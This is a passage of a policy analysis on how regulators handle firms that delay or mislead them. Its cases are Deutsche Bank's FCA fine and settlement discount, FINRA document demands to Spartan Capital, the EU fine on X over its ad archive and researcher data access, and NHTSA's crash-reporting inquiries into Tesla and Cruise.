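The FCA would have fined Deutsche Bank £324 million, but it took off 30%, or about £97 million, because the bank settled early. The whole investigation had cost £1,225,375, according to the FCA's *Freedom of Information* (2016), so the discount was almost 80 times what the FCA had spent.

The FCA gave the bank a 30% discount for settling "early", even though the recordings alone had taken more than two years. The discount rewarded the bank for not contesting the penalty, however badly it had behaved beforehand. Misleading the regulator did raise the starting figure, but the discount applied to the whole fine, including whatever part punished the bank's false statements.

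A good argument for such discounts is that, without them, a bank with large resources might contest every finding for years, as Lowry and Monchik are doing over much smaller sums. A settlement gives the regulator its money and a published account of what happened. But as things stood, a bank could answer late for years, settle at the end and still receive the full early-settlement discount. The FCA could keep most of the benefit of discounts by applying them only to the penalty for the original misconduct, not to the penalty for obstruction.

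In January 2017 the FCA fined Deutsche Bank £163 million for poor controls and, despite the bank's record, again took 30% off for settling early, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2017). The FCA did not accuse the bank of obstruction in that case, so it had less reason to withhold the discount.

The British discount also mattered less to the bank than it might seem. American authorities imposed penalties of about $2.2 billion on the same day, and a British subsidiary agreed to plead guilty to wire fraud, according to A&O Shearman's *US and UK Regulators and Authorities Fine Deutsche Bank*.

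### What made firms answer

Itemized letters helped FINRA get most of the missing material in the first Spartan investigation. Its June 2021 demand listed 20 open items, and by late August only four were left, before FINRA had threatened to suspend anyone. A firm that receives a precise list cannot easily claim to have finished. The letters also gave the hearing panel a dated record of what was missing. But writing such a list requires checking each delivery carefully, and FINRA sometimes made mistakes. Letters alone also failed to get any documents from Spartan in response to the net capital demand.

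Spartan produced the remaining documents every time it was threatened with suspension. But it could avoid suspension by answering at the last moment, and this was no harder after the fifth notice than after the first. The repeated notices counted against Lowry and Monchik only in the disciplinary case, years later.

It is too early to say whether personal liability works. Addressing demands to Lowry by name in 2022 made little difference, because he passed them to Monchik and did not check what she did with them. The penalties might make other executives more careful, but they came almost five years after the first Rule 8210 demand and are still on hold. Their clearest benefit is that managers can no longer expect to avoid liability just because a demand was addressed to someone else.

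Suspension is also a more believable threat against a firm of Spartan's size. Stopping Deutsche Bank from trading would hurt its customers and perhaps the wider market, so a regulator has to rely mainly on fines and courts. In another case, Dubai's financial regulator needed a court order after Deutsche Bank refused to obey a notice to produce documents, according to Afridi & Angell's *DFSA Imposes Record Fine on DB* (2020). The law firm also describes misleading emails from the bank's compliance team and says the investigation took two and a half years.

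### Records held abroad

A global firm can say that the records a regulator wants are in another country whose laws forbid it to hand them over, an excuse few small brokers can use. The claim is sometimes true, because privacy, bank secrecy and state secrecy laws can all conflict with a regulator's demand. American regulators ran into this when they sought Chinese companies' audit papers.

In Notice 25-11, FINRA reminded firms that Rule 8210 has no exception for foreign law, according to Gray Reed. Firms and their staff must produce records and testify wherever they are, even if local law makes this difficult. FINRA may also ask membership applicants to show that they can comply. Gray Reed suggests that firms check in advance whether they can retrieve records from foreign affiliates and outside suppliers and lawfully send them to the United States.

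The rule can be harsh on an employee who would break their own country's law by answering. But the firm chooses where to do business and store its records, and it can plan for the conflict before FINRA asks for anything. If foreign law were a complete defense, a firm could keep the records it least wants FINRA to see in the country with the strictest secrecy law.

FINRA takes a similar position on records that someone else holds. When Bongiovanni said he needed his former wife's consent to release some documents, FINRA reminded him that he had to produce any record he controlled or had a right to demand, even if another person had it.

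The BaFin episode also shows why a regulator should verify a firm's claim that foreign restrictions prevent it from sharing information. The regulator can ask the firm which law or order prevents this, then check with the foreign authority that supposedly imposed it. BaFin could have told the FCA that it had not forbidden Deutsche Bank to share the report.

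## Researchers' access to data from X

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outsiders a right to examine the largest online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 39 requires these platforms to keep a public, searchable archive of the advertisements they show. Article 40(12) requires them to give qualifying researchers publicly visible data, such as posts, shares and comments. Researchers can use this access to study risks such as election manipulation and illegal content without relying on the company's account.

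Both rules began to apply to X, formerly Twitter, on 28 August 2023. In December 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, fined X €120 million for breaking them and for misleading users with its blue "verified" checkmarks. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, describes this as the first fine on a very large platform under the act. The reasoning became public in January 2026, when the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee released the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) and presented it as proof of censorship. Most of the figures on researchers' applications are redacted in the released copy, but a few are visible.

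### An archive with a built-in wait

An Article 39 archive must keep each advertisement for a year after the platform last shows it. It must record the advertisement's content, who paid for it, whom it targeted and how many people it reached. People must be able to search the archive by several criteria at once through an API, which lets software request data automatically.

The search page of X's advertising archive required users to enter an advertiser, a country and a date range. Researchers could look up a known advertiser in one country, but could not find out who was advertising on a given subject or to a given group. In 2024 the research group AI Forensics found a pro-Russian advertising campaign on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission concluded that X's archive would not have revealed a similar campaign on X, because users had to know what to look for before searching.

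X also made every user wait 200 seconds for a report, even an empty one. The user's browser checked every two seconds whether the report was ready, and the tool released it only after exactly 100 checks. When the Commission's technical staff sent the 100 checks in quick succession, they got the same reports in about 15 seconds, with no errors.

A single 200-second wait is only a nuisance, but a researcher comparing 100 advertisers in all 27 EU countries would need 2,700 reports. Requesting them one after another would take more than six days, compared with about 11 hours at the faster speed.

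X told the Commission that each report "should take 3.334 minutes to process" whatever its size, and that its engineers monitored this. Yet it told users that the time depended on their search. It later denied slowing the tool deliberately, blamed its technical architecture and said a redesign would be costly and might cause errors. The Commission's faster reports are strong evidence against that explanation. It is still unclear why someone first chose 100 checks, and the number could have been a crude way of giving the server time to finish. But the wait was no longer an oversight once X knew about it and kept it.

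Other faults look more like neglect. X published its list of paid promotional posts as a 13-gigabyte file in which every entry appeared at least 57 times, so ordinary software could not open it. Without the duplicates, the file would have had fewer than three million entries instead of 161 million. In October 2023 a typo in a link stopped downloads for at least ten days, although two outside groups had reported the problem.

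Many advertisements were missing from X's archive altogether. A researcher at a Paris institute took a random sample of 250 advertisements that X had shown to 151 French users and found only 58% of them in the archive. X objected that the sample was small and covered one country, but a larger sample of 11,045 advertisements from big advertisers gave a similar result, 52%. Most of the missing advertisements seem to come from accounts that X had suspended or their owners had deleted, and these may well include the advertisers that researchers most want to study. An earlier test by the Mozilla Foundation and the research company CheckFirst had produced a better result for X, but it looked for ten advertisements the day after they appeared, which left little time for them to disappear.

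The API did not work either. The Commission tried it repeatedly and got an error message, even with a $100-a-month subscription. X's outside auditors had the same trouble in 2024 with every type of paid account. They still concluded that X complied with the duty to publish an archive, and X could cite that conclusion.

### A right that researchers had to discover

Twitter had long shared data with researchers. From 2021, its academic program gave thousands of them free access, but the company closed the program in spring 2023, a few months before Article 40(12) took effect. X says that in the first ten weeks under the new law, researchers could either buy access or email an address for questions about EU matters.

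| Type of access | Monthly price | Posts per month |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter's academic program, until spring 2023 | Free | 10 million |
| X Basic | $100 | 10,000 |
| X Pro | $5,000 | 1 million |
| X Enterprise | From $42,000 | Set by contract |
| Researchers approved under Article 40(12) | Free | 1 million |

Few researchers could afford a useful amount of data. According to a survey that the Commission cites, the end of the free program led researchers to halt or cancel more than 100 projects between April and November 2023.

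Researchers could apply by email for free, but X never told them so, and it received no requests that way. On 9 November 2023 X opened an application form, and it received 151 requests in two months. X argued that it would have granted free access to anyone who had asked by email. No one can test that claim, but the 151 requests show that a lack of interest was not the reason no one had applied by email.

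### Few approvals and little explanation

To qualify under Article 40(12), researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and show that they need it. They must also use it only for research that contributes to understanding "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, public health or fundamental rights. The platform decides whether they meet these conditions.

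X approved no one until 26 January 2024, almost five months after the duty began. Its first instructions to staff, from November 2023, contained no clear process for approving an application. By 8 May 2024 it had rejected 95.3% of the applications it had decided. The surviving figures in the decision fit that percentage, with 12 approvals and 243 rejections. (Fabbri gives 95.8%.)

Three employees reviewed the applications alongside other work. Between November and May they had to decide only about ten applications a week, and they rejected most at the first screening with a short standard email. This workload does not suggest a shortage of staff, and X had itself chosen how many people to assign.

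Applicants who passed the first screening could wait more than a month for a reply, but X treated their applications as withdrawn if they took more than two weeks to answer its questions. X notified nearly all successful applicants on one of two dates, 26 January or 22 April, regardless of when they had applied. The Commission took this as a sign that X was holding back finished decisions. Processing applications in batches can be an ordinary office practice, but a researcher studying an election may no longer need the data by the time the batch is ready.

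The rejection emails seldom explained what was wrong, and X did not read replies to them, so researchers could not correct a mistake or show that X had made one. Some told the Commission that they would not apply again, and others never applied because everyone they knew who had tried had failed to get access.

A high rejection rate does not prove that X was unfair, since many applications may have been weak. The Commission examined four rejections in detail and named eight others that seemed unjustified. Together, these doubtful rejections equalled the number of applications X had approved. X complained that the Commission had picked the worst examples. It had, so the sample cannot show how often X was wrong, but it can still show how X interpreted the law, and X defended that interpretation when challenged.

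### Narrow tests of purpose and place

X gave 123 of the 243 rejected applicants the same reason, that they did not seem to be using the data "solely" for research on systemic risks in the EU. In X's view, the research had to contribute directly and exclusively to that subject and examine how X's own design or operation caused the risk. The Commission read "solely" as a limit on what researchers do with the data. Under that reading, they cannot reuse it to train a commercial AI model, for example, but their project can cover other subjects or countries if it helps people understand risks in the EU. The law also covers risks from how people use a platform, so a study of coordinated disinformation qualifies even if it does not examine X's algorithms.

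One rejected project had EU funding and had already obtained data from other large platforms. X's staff wrote that the project concerned misinformation but not "misinformation around any systemic risk in the EU". In another case, X's files contained no argument for the rejection. X gave new reasons for several decisions after the Commission challenged them, when it was too late for the applicants to respond.

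X's reading also affected people it approved. One successful applicant had kept their proposal narrow so that it would be "impossible for X to reject". X still asked three times for confirmation that the project would study misinformation about elections and not misinformation in general. The approval figures can't show how much research is lost this way, because a researcher who drops half a project to get the other half approved is still counted as approved.

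X rejected two other applicants only because they worked outside the EU. X knew their locations from the start, but one of them answered questions for four months before learning that his location disqualified him. X argued that the DSA's access rules covered only researchers in the EU and that sending data abroad created privacy risks. The Commission replied that the research must concern the EU but the researcher can be anywhere. It also noted that X was selling data to customers outside the EU, so X presumably had a lawful way to send data abroad.

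### Rate limits, fees and scraping

Approved researchers could download a million posts a month, a tenth of what Twitter had allowed. X did not publish this limit, so researchers learned of it only after they had access, too late to request a higher one in their original applications. One researcher told X on 3 March 2024 that the limit was too low. He answered its detailed questions, but X had apparently not decided by late September. The first group's access was originally due to end on 30 June.

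X replied that other platforms had stricter limits and that one applicant had wanted only 250,000 posts a month, which shows the limit was enough for some projects. The Commission held that a platform must provide all the public data a qualifying project needs without undue delay, though it did not object to a standard limit. X could meet this requirement by stating the limit on the form and asking applicants whether they needed more.

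X defended its fees by arguing that researchers often have grants to pay for data. The one grant it cited would have covered about six weeks of the $5,000 tier. The Commission held that "shall give access" means free access, and added that even if a fee were allowed, it could not exceed the cost of providing the data.

Researchers can also collect public data themselves by scraping, which means using software to copy what appears on a website. Scraping lets them see which posts X recommends to different users and check whether the API leaves anything out. X's terms banned scraping without the company's written consent. University ethics boards are unlikely to approve a study that breaches a platform's terms, so the ban could stop a project even if X never enforced it.

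X pointed out that it could grant consent and said no researcher had asked. It also had reason to be cautious, because scrapers can overload servers, invade users' privacy and copy data for commercial use. But it ran the API partly to handle bulk requests more efficiently, which was a reason to give researchers an API they could use. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) explains that under the Commission's reading, qualifying researchers may scrape without asking first, because waiting for permission could itself be an undue delay. X could still block their software, and they would then have to prove that they qualify.

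### Complaints the Commission dropped

The Commission did not uphold every complaint in its preliminary findings of July 2024. It had objected that X gave researchers access for only about six months, but accepted that the limit was not in itself illegal after X explained that it offered extensions. X had by then extended access for all four researchers who asked, though only after the preliminary findings.

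The Commission also dropped its objections to questions about an organization's board members and indirect funding, and to the "unnecessary friction" of the application form. X had used a Google form but did not turn on the setting that sends applicants a copy of their answers. Some applicants had to ask for a copy so they could answer follow-up questions, and several never received one. The Commission still thought X should have turned it on, but did not treat this as a violation. Article 40(12) bans undue delay, and a platform can make an application more tiresome without delaying the result.

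### Unclear law and privacy

X's most general defense was that the law was unclear. The Commission had not issued guidance on the advertising archive or on access to public data, and X said it had made cautious choices in the meantime. The Commission answered that both duties applied directly, even without guidance. If platforms could wait for guidance before complying, they would have a reason to keep asking for more.

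X had a point that some of the act's wording is unclear. The act does not mention fees, and Marsh and Seiling report that this had worried researchers too. A company could also read "solely" narrowly in good faith. But unclear wording cannot explain why X took a month to answer an email or why an empty report took 200 seconds.

The privacy defense is weaker. X warned that a hostile government or a rival business could pose as a researcher, and that analyzing millions of posts can reveal sensitive patterns even when the posts are public. Both risks are real, but X offered the same data to anyone who paid $5,000 a month, which a hostile government could easily afford. Its standard rejection email even invited researchers to consider the paid options, and few of its rejections mentioned privacy or security.

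### Signs of intent

The DSA allows fines for negligent violations as well as intentional ones, so the Commission could fine X without proving that anyone meant to obstruct researchers. It nevertheless called the archive's 200-second wait intentional. It also wrote that one of the four rejections pointed to a "deliberate decision to avoid compliance", and that X's argument that guidance was missing hinted at a strategy to escape scrutiny.

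The evidence for the wait is much stronger than the evidence for the rest, because the Commission could measure the wait, remove it and compare the results. The rejections could also have come from untrained reviewers who misunderstood the law, and the approval process could have been missing because X had not prepared. However, X still had the software from a recently closed program that did much of what the law required.

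X also tended to act soon after the Commission did. It opened the application form four weeks after the Commission first asked how it was complying. It says it discovered and fixed the fault in the archive's API on 13 July 2024, the day after the preliminary findings, although CheckFirst had reported the problem eight months earlier. The API failed again when the Commission tested it in February 2025. X also began answering researchers on its online forum again in the summer of 2024. These steps suggest that X could have done more without pressure from the Commission, but they were small. In December 2025 the Commission found that X had made no material changes to the archive or to its process for giving researchers access.

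### The action plan

The Commission addressed its decision to Elon Musk personally and to three of his companies. It gave X 90 working days to submit a plan for fixing the archive and researchers' access. If a plan fails, the Commission can impose recurring penalties and eventually begin a procedure to block the service.

According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (16 July 2026), X promised better search features, faster reports and a working API for the archive. It will give eligible researchers free data, process applications faster and change its terms so that they no longer prohibit these researchers from scraping. X has six months to make these changes. An independent auditor will then check them, and X must carry out any recommendations.

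The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had advised in June that the plan was insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account. With the deadline in mid-January 2027, more than three years will have passed between the start of X's legal duties and an auditor's check of whether it meets them.

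Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, welcome the changes but find several gaps. X promises "appropriate volumes of data" without defining them. Its new terms will no longer forbid scraping, but the promise doesn't prevent X from blocking scrapers by technical means. They also worry that the auditor will check only whether X has a form, a fee waiver and a new contract. They note that X changed auditors after receiving the only critical report in the first round of the DSA's yearly audits, and that its 2024 audit had already shown that an auditor can reach a favorable conclusion even when the API is broken.

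They propose that the auditor compare what the API delivers with what users see. This would be a much better test, because X could pass it only by providing the data.

### Missing data at Meta and TikTok

The Commission opened investigations into researchers' access to data from Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in 2024. Bekavac and Palmieri tested whether the data that Instagram and TikTok give researchers is complete. During the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German federal election, they used fake accounts to record everything the two apps sent to a user's device. They then requested the same posts through Meta's and TikTok's research tools.

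Meta's tool left out 49% of the Instagram posts because the accounts behind them had too few followers. It also added posts after a delay of up to four days, so it never captured Stories and live streams that disappear within 24 hours. Between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, some after reaching millions of people. The rate was about twice as high for political content.

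The tools also omitted much of the information attached to each post. TikTok's research API provided 32 of the 186 data fields that its website sends to a browser, and Meta's provided 100 of 236. Many of the missing fields may be technical details that no researcher needs, but they also included labels showing that a platform had moderated a post or made it less visible, which are essential for studying how the platform treats content. Meta also allowed only 1,000 queries a week, and downloading the comments on a handful of popular posts could use them all.

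The tests covered one recommendation feed on each app during two elections, so the percentages may differ elsewhere. Platforms also have good reasons to leave out some posts, such as respecting a user's decision to delete one. Still, the results show that a platform can approve every applicant promptly and charge nothing, yet give them all incomplete data. The DSA does not define "publicly accessible" data, so each platform can decide how much of its data to open to scrutiny. Meta has changed its own definition three times since it launched its tool. Bekavac and Palmieri argue that the term should cover anything a platform recommends to its users, with safeguards for privacy.

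### Letting a public authority decide

Article 40(4) of the DSA creates a separate route to data that the public cannot see, such as internal records of how a platform recommends posts. To use it, researchers must belong to a research organization and apply to a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator decides whether they qualify and, if they do, sends the platform a formal request for the data. In 2025, the Commission set out the procedure in a delegated act, a kind of supplementary regulation, and the route fully opened that October, according to Marsh and Seiling.

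The platform can ask the coordinator to change a request if it does not have the data, or if sharing it would seriously threaten security or trade secrets. It has 15 days to do so and must propose another way to meet the request. The coordinator then decides. The platform therefore can't reject a researcher by applying its own reading of "solely", and it has to explain its objections to an official who can compare them with those of other platforms. Outside access to AI models raises the same question of who should decide.

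Oddly, a more independent body controls access to the more sensitive data. A researcher who wants public posts must still persuade the platform, and Marsh and Seiling say it remains unclear how to challenge an unfounded rejection. They expect the coordinators' decisions to help, because the two routes share several conditions, including data protection and independence from commercial interests. If a coordinator has accepted a university's security measures, a platform will find it harder to call the same measures inadequate.

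However, sending every request for public data through a coordinator could create new delays. Regulators can be slow too, as Sweden's data protection authority was in the Spotify case, and studies of elections often can't wait. It would be faster to let researchers apply to the platform first and appeal to the coordinator if the platform refuses or misses a deadline. The platform could then approve straightforward requests in days, but it would no longer make the final decision on who may study it.

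## Crash reports on automated driving

Data brokers, federal agencies and X had to respond to requests, but a company must file an incident report without being asked, and the authority may not know there is anything to ask about. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required such reports for crashes involving automated driving since 2021 under its Standing General Order. Lawmakers placed similar duties on developers of general AI systems years later.

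Under the order, Tesla reported many crashes months late. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, reported a crash on time but left out the worst part.

### Who reports, and how fast

The order covers two kinds of technology. A driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed, but the driver must stay fully attentive. An automated driving system, such as a robotaxi's, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) applied to carmakers, suppliers of equipment and software, and operators of automated fleets, but only if the agency had named and served them. The order now names 106 companies. A company NHTSA overlooks has no duty to report, much as an unregistered data broker receives no requests through DROP.

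A crash counts if it happened on a public road and the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Drivers often grab the wheel just before a collision, so a shorter window would miss some crashes that the system helped to cause. Tesla's published safety statistics use a five-second window, according to a letter from US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

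The original order gave companies one calendar day to report any serious crash. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) added a five-day limit for crashes that led only to a tow or an inflated airbag. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) removed the one-day limit.

| In force from | Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | Tow-away or airbag only | Minor crashes of automated systems | Month with nothing to report |
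|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | One day, with an update on day 10 | One day, with an update on day 10 | Monthly | Company must confirm it |
| May 2023 | One day, with an update on day 10 | Five days | Monthly | Company must confirm it |
| June 2025 | Five days | Five days, but tow-aways count only for automated systems | Monthly, with some crashes under $1,000 exempt | No report |

ConsumerAffairs' *Tesla faces new federal probe into delayed accident reporting* quotes Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, who said companies had told the government that crash reporting was "way too expensive." NHTSA's figures give that complaint little support. The agency estimates that a report takes two hours and that about 110 companies spend a total of 19,208 hours a year on the reduced reporting requirement, or roughly 175 hours each. The old requirement took 31,319 hours a year. However, a few companies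 file far more reports than average, and the carmakers' trade group disputed the estimates.

Two of the 2025 changes also made missing reports harder to notice. Companies no longer have to confirm each month that they had nothing to report, a requirement that gave them a reason to check. A company that files no report may have had no crashes, or it may not have looked for any. The order also used to require a carmaker and its software supplier to report the same crash separately, which let NHTSA compare their accounts. One report is now enough unless the other company has materially different information. NHTSA considered the extra reports duplicative, and many of them probably were.

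NHTSA made no further changes to the order in 2026. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published that May, it responded to fourteen public comments, rejected the carmakers' request for five business days instead of five calendar days, and said it planned to write the order into its regulations.

Under the order, the deadline also keeps running while a company waits for NHTSA to answer a question about a report. A company that lacks some of the required information must file what it has, explain what is missing and update the report later.

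### Tesla's late reports

On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit query into Tesla's crash reports. An audit query is its standard process for checking whether a company has met its legal duties. NHTSA wrote in *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) that Tesla had submitted many reports several months or more after the crashes. Tesla should have reported most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice of them. It had sent many of the late reports in a single batch and the others on a rolling basis.

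Tesla told the agency that the timing was due to a problem with its data collection, which it had since fixed. According to NHTSA's later letters, communication equipment in some cars may not have worked properly, and some data that should have alerted Tesla to crashes had not done so. When Tesla recognized the problem, it began searching the older data for crashes it should have reported.

This could explain the batch, because a company that discovers a backlog will naturally file much of it at once, but a company that had been holding reports back could produce the same pattern. The 123 late reports on NHTSA's list have serial numbers that fall into several tight runs, such as 13 reports between 7383 and 7399 and ten between 9770 and 9780. If the numbers follow the order of filing, Tesla sent late reports in several bursts. A single fault with a single repair would not easily explain that,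 but a slow review of old data might.

### When the company controls the clock

The deadline runs from the day a company receives "notice" of a crash. The order counts information from any source as notice, including a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit, even if the company has not verified it. In 2026 NHTSA repeated that notice is not limited to telematics, the data that cars send back to their maker.

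Even under this definition, the start of the reporting period often depends on the company's own detection systems. If a car sends no data and nobody complains, the company has no notice and the period never starts. A company with poor detection therefore faces fewer reporting deadlines.

Suppose a car crashes on 1 March and sends its data that day, but a software fault hides the crash until an engineer finds it on 1 August. The company files a report on 3 August. If it received notice when the data arrived, the five-day deadline was 6 March and the report is 150 days late. If it received notice when the engineer found the crash, the report is three days early.

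The wording seems to favor the earlier date, because notice includes information "received from any internal or external source", whether or not anyone has verified it. But the order does not expressly cover unread data. Tesla has a much better defense if the car never sent anything. It may therefore be liable for the delay in reporting crashes that were in its unread data, but not crashes its cars failed to transmit, even though NHTSA learned of both months late.

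The crashes that cars fail to transmit may be among the worst. Markey and Blumenthal point out that Tesla's automated system receives no data when a crash destroys the car's communication equipment, and that this has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that damage and poor reception can prevent it from capturing some events. NHTSA partly makes up for this by checking police reports, news stories and consumer complaints for crashes that companies have not reported.

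### What NHTSA asked Tesla

On 10 October 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla seven sets of questions (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). For each of the 123 reports, it asked when Tesla first received notice and why the report came so long after the crash. Where Tesla had named an internal data review as its source, NHTSA also asked when the first employee was notified. The gap between the two dates would show how long Tesla had the data before anyone there was told of the crash.

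NHTSA also asked Tesla to explain several vague labels it had entered for how it learned of crashes. One was "Data Privacy Request", which may mean that Tesla learned of a crash only because a customer asked for their data.

NHTSA also asked Tesla for a history of its reporting process since August 2021, a chronology of outages, details of any faulty equipment in the cars, and a list of changes to its automatic alerts. It asked whether Tesla had finished reviewing the older data and whether any other data might still be incomplete.

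NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people. The Independent had covered the crash in September 2025, under a headline saying that Tesla blamed a drunk driver. Tesla may have had data showing that its system was not engaged. But an allegation can give a company notice of a crash even if the company's own data contradict it, so NHTSA asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that its data do not support.

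This was the second version of the letter. The first, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) of 25 September, had required Tesla to list every reportable crash that it knew of from consumer claims but had not reported. In October, NHTSA asked only how Tesla handles such claims. The original request was much stronger because NHTSA could have checked a list of crashes against the complaints it had received itself. A description of Tesla's process could be accurate and still reveal none of the missing crashes. The list would also have required Tesla to identify each of its own violations, which gave it a reason to object, though NHTSA may simply have thought the request too broad.

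The new letter moved the due date from 6 to 21 November, and Tesla filed what it called an "initial response" on the final day. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), sent the same day, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts confidential "in perpetuity", arguing that competitors could exploit details of its software and of how it finds and investigates crashes. The query still appears to be open, with no published finding or penalty. If NHTSA grants Tesla's request in full, outsiders may never be able to judge whether a data fault explains the delays.

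### Redacted crash narratives

Tesla also keeps parts of its crash reports from the public. NHTSA publishes data from the reports every month, but a company can claim that three parts are confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. The company must bracket the words in the narrative that it considers confidential and justify the claim in a separate request. NHTSA tells companies to keep these claims narrow.

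In a complaint published by Senator Markey's office, senators said Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details of its crashes. They asked NHTSA why it allowed this. Without a report's narrative of the crash, a reader may learn that a car hit a cyclist but not what the car did beforehand.

NHTSA had answered similar complaints in its May notice, explaining that federal law prevents it from releasing confidential business information, even to state governments, and that it would keep reviewing what it could publish. Confidentiality is a good reason to protect real trade secrets, such as how the software classifies objects, but a weaker reason to withhold the basic facts of a crash, which NHTSA describes as widely available from the police.

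The larger problem is that the agency redacts whatever a company claims is confidential before anyone decides whether the claim is valid. A company can therefore keep information from the public for as long as the review takes, even if its claim eventually fails.

These redactions prevent outsiders from comparing Tesla's account with a police report or checking whether NHTSA is investigating the right crashes. NHTSA still receives the full narrative, so it can still investigate a defect.

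### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

Under the version of the order then in force, Cruise had one day to report the crash and had to file an update on the tenth day. It filed both reports, but neither mentioned the dragging, according to NHTSA's consent order of September 2024, a negotiated settlement. The omission changed the meaning of the reports because, although another driver had caused the first collision, Cruise's own software had pulled the car over with a person under it.

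A company with one day to report may not yet know everything, and the order allows for that, but Cruise could not rely on this excuse. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm it hired to investigate its conduct, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew of the dragging before Cruise met officials on 3 October. Staff tried to show the officials a video, but internet problems interrupted it, and the staff did not mention the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them.

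Federal prosecutors took a harsher view, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted to the Department of Justice that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. This admission is stronger evidence of intent than the findings of a law firm Cruise was paying, even though companies sometimes settle to avoid a trial.

| Authority | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|
| California's motor vehicle department, October 2023 | Suspended its driverless permits |
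| California's utilities commission, June 2024 | $112,500 penalty |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty, a plan to correct its reporting, and at least two years of extra oversight |
| Department of Justice, November 2024 | $500,000 fine and a deferred prosecution, in which prosecutors drop the charge if the company keeps to its terms |

The fines totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. The suspension came only three weeks after the crash and did far more damage because it stopped Cruise from running driverless cars in its main market. The motor vehicle department cited both danger to the public and Cruise's misrepresentations, so the suspension was not purely a penalty for poor reporting. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

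Like Deutsche Bank's false claim about BaFin, Cruise's omission went beyond procedural friction. NHTSA could see from the dates that Tesla's reports were late, but nothing in Cruise's first report showed that anything was missing.

### The anti-delay terms in the October letter

NHTSA's October letter to Tesla contains several terms that make it harder to answer late or incompletely. Under the most useful one, Tesla had to request any extension at least five business days before the due date and, even if NHTSA granted it, still send whatever it had by the original date. Tesla therefore could not use one difficult question to delay its answers to the easier ones.

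If FINRA had imposed this term on Spartan Capital, the firm would have had to send the records already in its files in the spring of 2021, while it looked for the rest. But the letter does not set a minimum for the partial response or a final date for the remainder, so a company could send a few pages on the due date and delay the rest. Tesla's public letter does not show whether its "initial response" was substantial or thin.

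Tesla also had to number its answers, repeat each question word for word above the answer, and state where the information came from and when it was last gathered. NHTSA required spreadsheets for the questions about individual reports and outages. It also told Tesla to organize its documents to match the questions and explain any document that was unclear on its own. This format lets an investigator find an unanswered question in minutes. It also prevents the problem Amazon's customers faced, in which an answer may be complete but nobody can find anything in it.

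If Tesla could not answer a question, it had to give the reason. If it withheld anything under a legal privilege, such as the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice, it had to supply a log identifying each item, with its date, subject, sender and recipients, and the reason the privilege applied. NHTSA could then challenge a particular claim of privilege without seeing the document. Writing these entries also takes work, which discourages a company from withholding thousands of documents.

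The September version also forbade redactions inside relevant documents "in the normal course", and NHTSA dropped that sentence in October. The log still covers items that Tesla withholds as privileged, but the letter no longer expressly prevents Tesla from blacking out a passage for another reason, such as believing it is irrelevant.

The October letter also did not require sworn answers. NHTSA can demand them, as it did in September 2026 when it ordered Tesla to prove that its Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel, meets federal safety standards. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla had to answer under oath, with $139 million at stake. An oath gives the person who signs a personal reason to check that the answer is true, though it does not make the company answer faster.

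### What a day of delay costs

The letter warned Tesla that each violation could cost it as much as $27,874 a day, though the total for one connected set of violations could not exceed $139,356,994. The same limits apply to late crash reports under the 2025 order. The penalty grows faster if the agency counts more violations.

| Violations running at once | Maximum penalty per day | Days to reach the cap |
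|---|---|---|
| 1 | $27,874 | About 5,000 |
| 7, one for each set of questions | $195,118 | About 714 |
| 100 | $2,787,400 | About 50 |
| 123, one for each listed report | $3,428,502 | About 41 |

If NHTSA treated an unanswered letter as a single violation, Tesla could ignore it for more than 13 years before its fines reached the cap. A month of silence would cost at most about $836,000. If the agency counted each of the 123 late reports separately, the same month would cost more than $100 million. Numbering questions and reports therefore helps with enforcement as well as with reading the answers, because the agency can count each failure separately. But the letter does not specify how NHTSA would count them, and a company would probably argue that one software fault is one violation.

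Once a company's penalties reach the $139 million cap, further delay doesn't increase them. If each of the 123 reports was three months late, the uncapped total would be around $300 million, more than twice the maximum. Tesla's revenue in 2024 was nearly $98 billion, so even the full $139 million is only about half a day's sales.

These are also maximums, and NHTSA may ask for much less. When Cruise filed its reports in 2023, the limits were $26,315 a day and about $131.6 million in total. Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million, which was about 1% of the total limit, or about the maximum for 57 days of a single violation.

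## What the cases have in common and where they differ

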